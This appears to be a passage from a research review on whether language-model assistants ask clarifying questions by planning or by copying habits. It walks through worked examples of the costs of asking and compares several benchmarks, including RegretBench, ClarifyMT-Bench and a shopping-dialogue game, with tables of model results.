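Training correctly favours the question before the division but favours the summary afterwards, because dividing makes a small loss count as much as a large gain. Single-reply comparisons lead to the same mistake, but here it happens even though the reward arrives after the user has answered. M R and colleagues don't divide, and CIGAsk avoids the reversal here because asking doesn't reduce its score for the answer. A developer who combined the division with a realistic penalty for questions would get the reversal, unless each group mixed users with different goals.

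The results have also been narrow. CIGAsk worked on three collections of questions, but the team trained a separate model for each, and GPT-4o played the user in both training and the main tests. M R and colleagues tested one model on one task, where participants could look at the target image whenever they liked. People who want a report shortened often don't have such a fixed picture of the result. Ortega and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect worse results outside the training tasks, since the Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only for the mixture of tasks used in training. A model trained where 95% of people want summaries would send everyone a summary. With the users in the running example, it would score 0.6 instead of 0.9.

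### What is known about deployed assistants

The developers of the most widely used assistants publish little about the rewards they train on, so outsiders can't tell how often those rewards cover a whole conversation with a user whose goal is hidden. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues described single-step preference training as the usual practice. Downloadable models offer some indirect evidence. Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's full training when M R and colleagues began their work, and it rarely asked questions when free to choose. Qwen2.5 with the ReAct instructions asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions in PACIFIC and 41% of the clear ones.

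Reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as programming, differs from reinforcement learning on long conversations. If the task description contains everything needed and no user is present, asking a question only uses up a turn. This training rewards planning over many steps, but it gives a model no experience of questions helping and could even teach it to stop asking them. GPT-5's good use of questions in Battleship might come from rewards like those in this section, from its reasoning, or from both. Its developer hasn't published enough to tell which.

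## Telling conditioning from planning by behaviour

Outsiders rarely know which rewards shaped an assistant, so they must judge it by its behaviour. When a user writes "shorten this report", a model that copies a habit of asking and a planner that weighs the usefulness of each question may send the same message. Their behaviour differs only when someone changes how useful the question is.

### What moves a planner's questions

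In the running example, a planner asks "which version?" because the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking. It would stop asking if the penalty rose enough or the value of the answer fell enough. The copying model in this table learned from transcripts in which 30% of assistants asked, whatever the circumstances.

| Change to the running example | Planner | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
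| None | Asks | Asks 30% of the time |
| The penalty for asking rises to 0.5 | Sends the summary | Asks 30% of the time |
| Users always answer "either is fine" | Sends the summary | Asks 30% of the time |
| Users always correct a wrong version, with a penalty of 0.2 | Sends the summary and waits | Asks 30% of the time |
| The belief in a summary rises to 0.95 | Sends the summary | Asks 30% of the time |
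| The belief is 0.95 and the wrong version scores −5 | Asks | Asks 30% of the time |
| "Who is it for?" has a slightly lower penalty than "which version?" | Asks "which version?" | Asks whichever question the transcripts contain |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the correction test on their own program, which asked less when users could object.

The penalty at which a model stops asking questions is better evidence of whether it is planning than the direction in which its behaviour changes. A planner stops when the penalty exceeds the probability of the less likely goal, which is 0.4 if its belief in the more likely goal is 0.6, and 0.1 if that belief is 0.9. An experimenter could state the penalty in the instructions, raise it in small steps, and check whether the stopping point changes with the belief. A model that has only learned that people ask less when questions are unwelcome might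 also ask less as the penalty rises, but it would have no reason to stop at the same penalties as a planner. The experimenter would also need to estimate the model's belief, for example by making it reply many times without asking and counting how often it sends each version.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on people. Its 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. With a long menu, participants chose to ask more often when the customer was equally likely to want either kind. With a short menu, that uncertainty led them to list everything instead. A planner would do the same, because asking helps little when another reply suits every customer and takes little effort.

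In the second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask for clarification or to act when a friend told them to do something. A mistake could be trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher out of 100 when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one, but the estimated effect of serious mistakes was only about 4.5 points. Adding a third possible meaning had no effect on asking, although it makes a guess less likely to be right. People therefore respond to the stakes, but less precisely than a planner would.

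*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compared people with two language models as they followed instructions that sometimes left out a detail. One partner left out only what a listener could reasonably infer, and the other was less reliable. People asked for clarification more often with the less reliable partner, even though they received no reply. Both models detected the missing details but asked at nearly every incomplete instruction from either partner, without using the reliable partner's habits to infer what was missing. The same difference would arise in the running example if the user were a colleague who always writes "shorten" for a trimmed text and "summarise" for a summary. A planner that had learned this habit wouldn't need to ask.

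### Why one count shows little

Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests are as unclear as the one in the running example, with a belief of 0.6, and the other 70 have a belief of 0.95. Every assistant in this table sends the more likely version when it doesn't ask.

| Assistant | Questions per 100 requests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the 30 unclear requests | 30 | 0.935 |
| Asks about 30% of requests, chosen at random | 30 | 0.862 |
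| Never asks | 0 | 0.845 |
| Asks about 30 of the clear requests | 30 | 0.830 |

Three of these assistants ask equally often, yet one scores lower than the assistant that never asks. A count of questions also depends on how many the test allows. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) let models ask one, two or three questions before a search, and their ranking changed with the limit. With a single question, a model must pick the best one immediately, while a higher limit rewards models that keep choosing well. The type of user matters too. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test on software projects, models differed in how soon they stopped asking and how much they adjusted to the user's way of communicating.

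### How a copying model could pass

A model that learned from people who ask questions sensibly copies their judgement in similar conversations, so it could pass most of the tests in the first table if the changes appeared in a familiar form, such as "I'm boarding in five minutes".

An experimenter can make the test harder to pass by copying if the penalty depends on something arbitrary. Suppose the instructions say that any question beginning with "which" subtracts 0.5 from the score and any other question subtracts 0.1. A planner would ask "Do you want a summary or the full text with fewer words?" to incur the smaller penalty. Habits copied from transcripts give a model no reason to avoid "which", because nobody in the transcripts faced such a rule. A model might still pass by working out the scores in its reasoning, but it would then be planning.

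Models trained on a reward can fail the same tests for a different reason. If the penalty for asking never varied during training, they had no chance to learn to respond to changes in it.

### A game with a fixed penalty for each question

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a game in which the value of every question can be calculated. It uses shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item without identifying it, as in "How much does that one over there cost?" The assistant sees the conversation and a list of the items the customer could mean, with their prices, brands, sizes, review scores and positions. It can ask at most three questions, each about one attribute, and a script answers truthfully. Naming an item ends the game and scores 1 if the item is right or −1 if it is wrong. Each question subtracts 0.1.

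An oracle that always asks about the most informative attribute shows how many questions each conversation needs. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need none, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or can't be settled.

The team compared several uses of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- The default model received only the conversation, the list, and an instruction to respond as a shopping assistant.
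- Two other versions had no extra training. One had instructions never to ask, and the other asked only while its confidence in a single item was below 0.6.
- The imitation model learned from the oracle's questions and answers.
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, started from the imitation model. It ran four complete conversations for each request and credited each one by comparison with the others.
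- ArCHer, also starting from the imitation model, trained a second network to estimate the value of each message.
- BACE, the team's own method, left the imitation model unchanged. It used reinforcement learning to train a small chooser, which picks between a question and an answer that the imitation model has proposed.

| Method | Right item | Questions per conversation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
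| Default model | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Never asks | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Asks when confidence is low | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Imitation of the oracle | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

The default model asked the most questions and earned the least. It asked in 51.9% of the conversations that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that needed one. In a separate set of conversations, 368 of its opening replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers (such as adding the item to the customer's cart) or other follow-ups rather than attempts to clarify, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant.

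The confidence rule asked almost exactly as many questions as the imitation model but found the right item much less often. It skipped 40% of the ambiguous conversations.

Imitation worked because the oracle asked the questions that someone who didn't know the item would need to ask. Ordinary demonstrators who know the goal don't do this. A model trained only to predict demonstrations like the oracle's can behave almost like a planner. Deciding whether to ask was easy here, because clear conversations listed only one item, but deciding when to stop was harder. In conversations that needed two questions, the imitation model asked exactly two 89.1% of the time, BACE 85.3%, GRPO 70.2% and ArCHer 64.7%. In the 48 hardest conversations, BACE most often asked the same number of questions as the oracle, at 83.3%, against 66.7% for imitation.

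One of the five GRPO runs went badly, which the average doesn't show. In that run, the model gradually stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more. GRPO divides credit by the spread within each group, which can make training favour guessing, but the study doesn't establish whether this caused the failure.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy argue that imitation can't respond to the cost of a question, because its training counts an unnecessary question and a wrong item equally, as mismatches with the oracle. They didn't test this, because they kept the cost at 0.1 throughout. Their chooser would also need more training to adapt to a new cost, since its inputs include the number of remaining items but not the cost. On every run, over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still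 possible.

A small change in the cost of a question wouldn't have distinguished the methods. With two equally likely items left, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right item and then guessing scores 1 minus the question's cost. Asking is therefore better at any cost below 1, and the game's cost is only 0.1. At a cost of 1.2, a planner would guess, while the imitation model would still ask and score −0.2.

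### Comparing a model with a reference planner

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score whole conversations against a planner instead of counting questions. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model an ambiguous request, such as who the main actors are in *Red Dust*, a title several films share. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each question to a detail that distinguishes the possible meanings, or marks it as irrelevant, and GPT-5 Nano writes the user's replies. The model scores 1 for identifying the right meaning, and loses points for the number of tokens it writes, for irrelevant or repeated questions, and for failing to commit to an answer.

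*Regret* is the reference planner's score minus the model's score. *Normalised regret* divides this by the planner's advantage over the best immediate guess, so a model that matches the planner gets 0 and one that does no better than guessing gets 1. In the running example, the planner scores 0.9 and the best guess scores 0.6. The model that copied the habit of asking 30% of the time scores 0.63, so its regret is 0.27. Its normalised regret is 0.27 ÷ 0.3 = 0.9, which means it gained only a tenth of what asking could add.

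Ta and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting on questions from two public collections. This table shows six of them.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 73.2% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
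| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and ended up hardly better than a guesser. Of the three models run both with and without reasoning, two had lower regret with it, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had slightly higher regret. K2-Think V2's extreme figure mostly reflects the length of its messages, which lowered its score by about 4.6 on average. For three models not shown here (GPT-5.4 Nano, Nemotron 3 Super and K2-V2), the published parts of the score add up to a number far from the published total.

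Low regret on this benchmark isn't strong evidence of planning. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant meaning because asking about those would be unnatural, so almost every remaining request justifies a question. A model with a fixed habit of asking one sensible question and then answering would probably do well, and the benchmark would seldom show it asking when it shouldn't. The costs also stayed the same in every run.

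Adding instructions on when to ask, with short examples, lowered normalised regret only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.71 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and from 0.74 to 0.73 for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models also asked slightly fewer questions. Ta and colleagues conclude that such prompts can fundamentally alter a model's policy, which seems too strong for changes this small.

The type of user made a larger difference. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.07 questions of cooperative users, 1.98 of vague ones and 2.33 of users who contradicted themselves. Llama 4 Maverick's questions rose from 1.63 to 2.47. A planner can also ask more questions when answers get worse, but it doesn't always. In the running example, a planner asks one question if the answers are truthful. If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it asks about 1.7 on average, because a surprising answer is worth checking. If answers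 are right only 60% of the time, it asks none. A test could make answers steadily less reliable and check whether the model's questions first increase and then stop.

### Asking too little and asking too much

The table of predictions includes a user whose answers reveal nothing. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this with users who refuse to clarify. The researchers wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each one with six simulated users, for 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. One user answers precisely, one refuses to explain, and the other four are vague, off topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the model must either ask a question or answer the request. Answering counts as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking another question generally counts as correct after the other four kinds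 of reply.

This table shows how often four of the ten models made the choice that the benchmark counts as correct.

| Model | After a precise reply (answer) | After a vague reply (ask again) | After a refusal (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |

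Luo and colleagues emphasise that models ask too little as conversations get longer. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% on the first turn to 20.9% on the third, and GPT-4.1's from 77.7% to 55.9%. The same table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash making the opposite error. It usually asked again after the user had refused to explain, although another question would probably have been useless. This is some of the clearest evidence here of asking that doesn't depend on the value of an answer, but it isn't conclusive, because a user who refuses one question may answer another. A second question can also be reasonable after one precise reply if the request, such as "Help me write a report", leaves a lot open.

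ClarifyMT-Bench labels each turn in advance and does not penalize questions. A model could therefore score well with a simple rule, such as asking again whenever the last reply was unclear. A planner could disagree with the labels, for example by giving up on a user who keeps contradicting themselves.

Prompting sometimes shifted the errors instead of removing them. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step lowered its average accuracy from 71.2% to 64.7%, and it answered after a precise reply only 12.7% of the time, down from 48.3%. The same prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 57.9% to 66.4%. Luo and colleagues' method, ClarifyAgent, has the model track missing details, guess the type of user and then decide what to do next, each in a separate step. It raised the two models' averages to about 88%. Part of that gain may come from the method's list of user types, which contains the six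 types the benchmark simulates.

*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models benefit from being able to respond to each other. Two copies of a model each hold information that the other lacks, such as a photograph or a chess position, and have to solve a problem together. Each copy can write 128 tokens in total, over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Good planners should never do worse with more turns, because they could always spread the two-turn conversation over them. In most cases, though, the five models' scores stayed flat or fell as turns were added. When the task was to pick out a photograph and the limit was 16 turns, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, so it answered before using most of its chances to learn more. Scores rose clearly in one game, where the players had to find a record that both of them held, but often because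 extra turns allowed more lucky guesses.

### When rarely asking is the right choice

A planner that uses answers badly should ask less. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that can ask before they act on an instruction, gives a condition that allows for this. Let L be the expected loss from acting now, q the cost of a question, and κ the expected loss from mistakes made after the answer. Asking is better only if

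q + κ < L

In the running example, L is 0.4 and q is 0.1, so asking scores higher than guessing only if κ is below 0.3, which means the assistant must send the right version more than 70% of the time after the user names it. If it succeeds only 65% of the time, asking scores 0.55 and guessing scores 0.6. An observer who assumes the assistant follows answers perfectly would count its guess as a failure to plan.

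Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, show that models can learn to ask for clarification and still usually get the final answer wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, the financial questions that Li and colleagues also used. Llama went from asking for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions to 68.1%, and Qwen from 5.3% to 71.3%. But when the fine-tuned models asked, Llama's final answers were correct only 28.4% of the time and Qwen's only 18.0%.

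Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main bottleneck, but some of the errors have other causes. When the fine-tuned models answered clear questions directly, they were right only 38.0% and 35.7% of the time, so they had trouble with the accounts themselves. They may also have asked the wrong question, since the simulated user replied "irrelevant" unless the question matched the expected one. The study gives no credit for a direct answer to an ambiguous question, so it doesn't show how often a guess would have been right, or whether asking was worthwhile for these models.

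Answers can also do harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing an agent too many questions made it less effective, apparently because the extra exchanges distracted it. A planner that included this effect in κ would stop asking sooner.

A fair test would therefore compare each model's questions with what that model could gain from the answers. The tester could score the model's replies to "shorten this report" and to "shorten this report to one paragraph", which supplies the missing detail. If the improvement is smaller than the penalty for asking, the model is right not to ask. The tester could then tell the model that a more capable writer will produce the final text once the goal is clear. This lowers κ without changing the request, user or penalty, so a planner that had been guessing because its own mistakes limited what it could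 gain from an answer should begin to ask.
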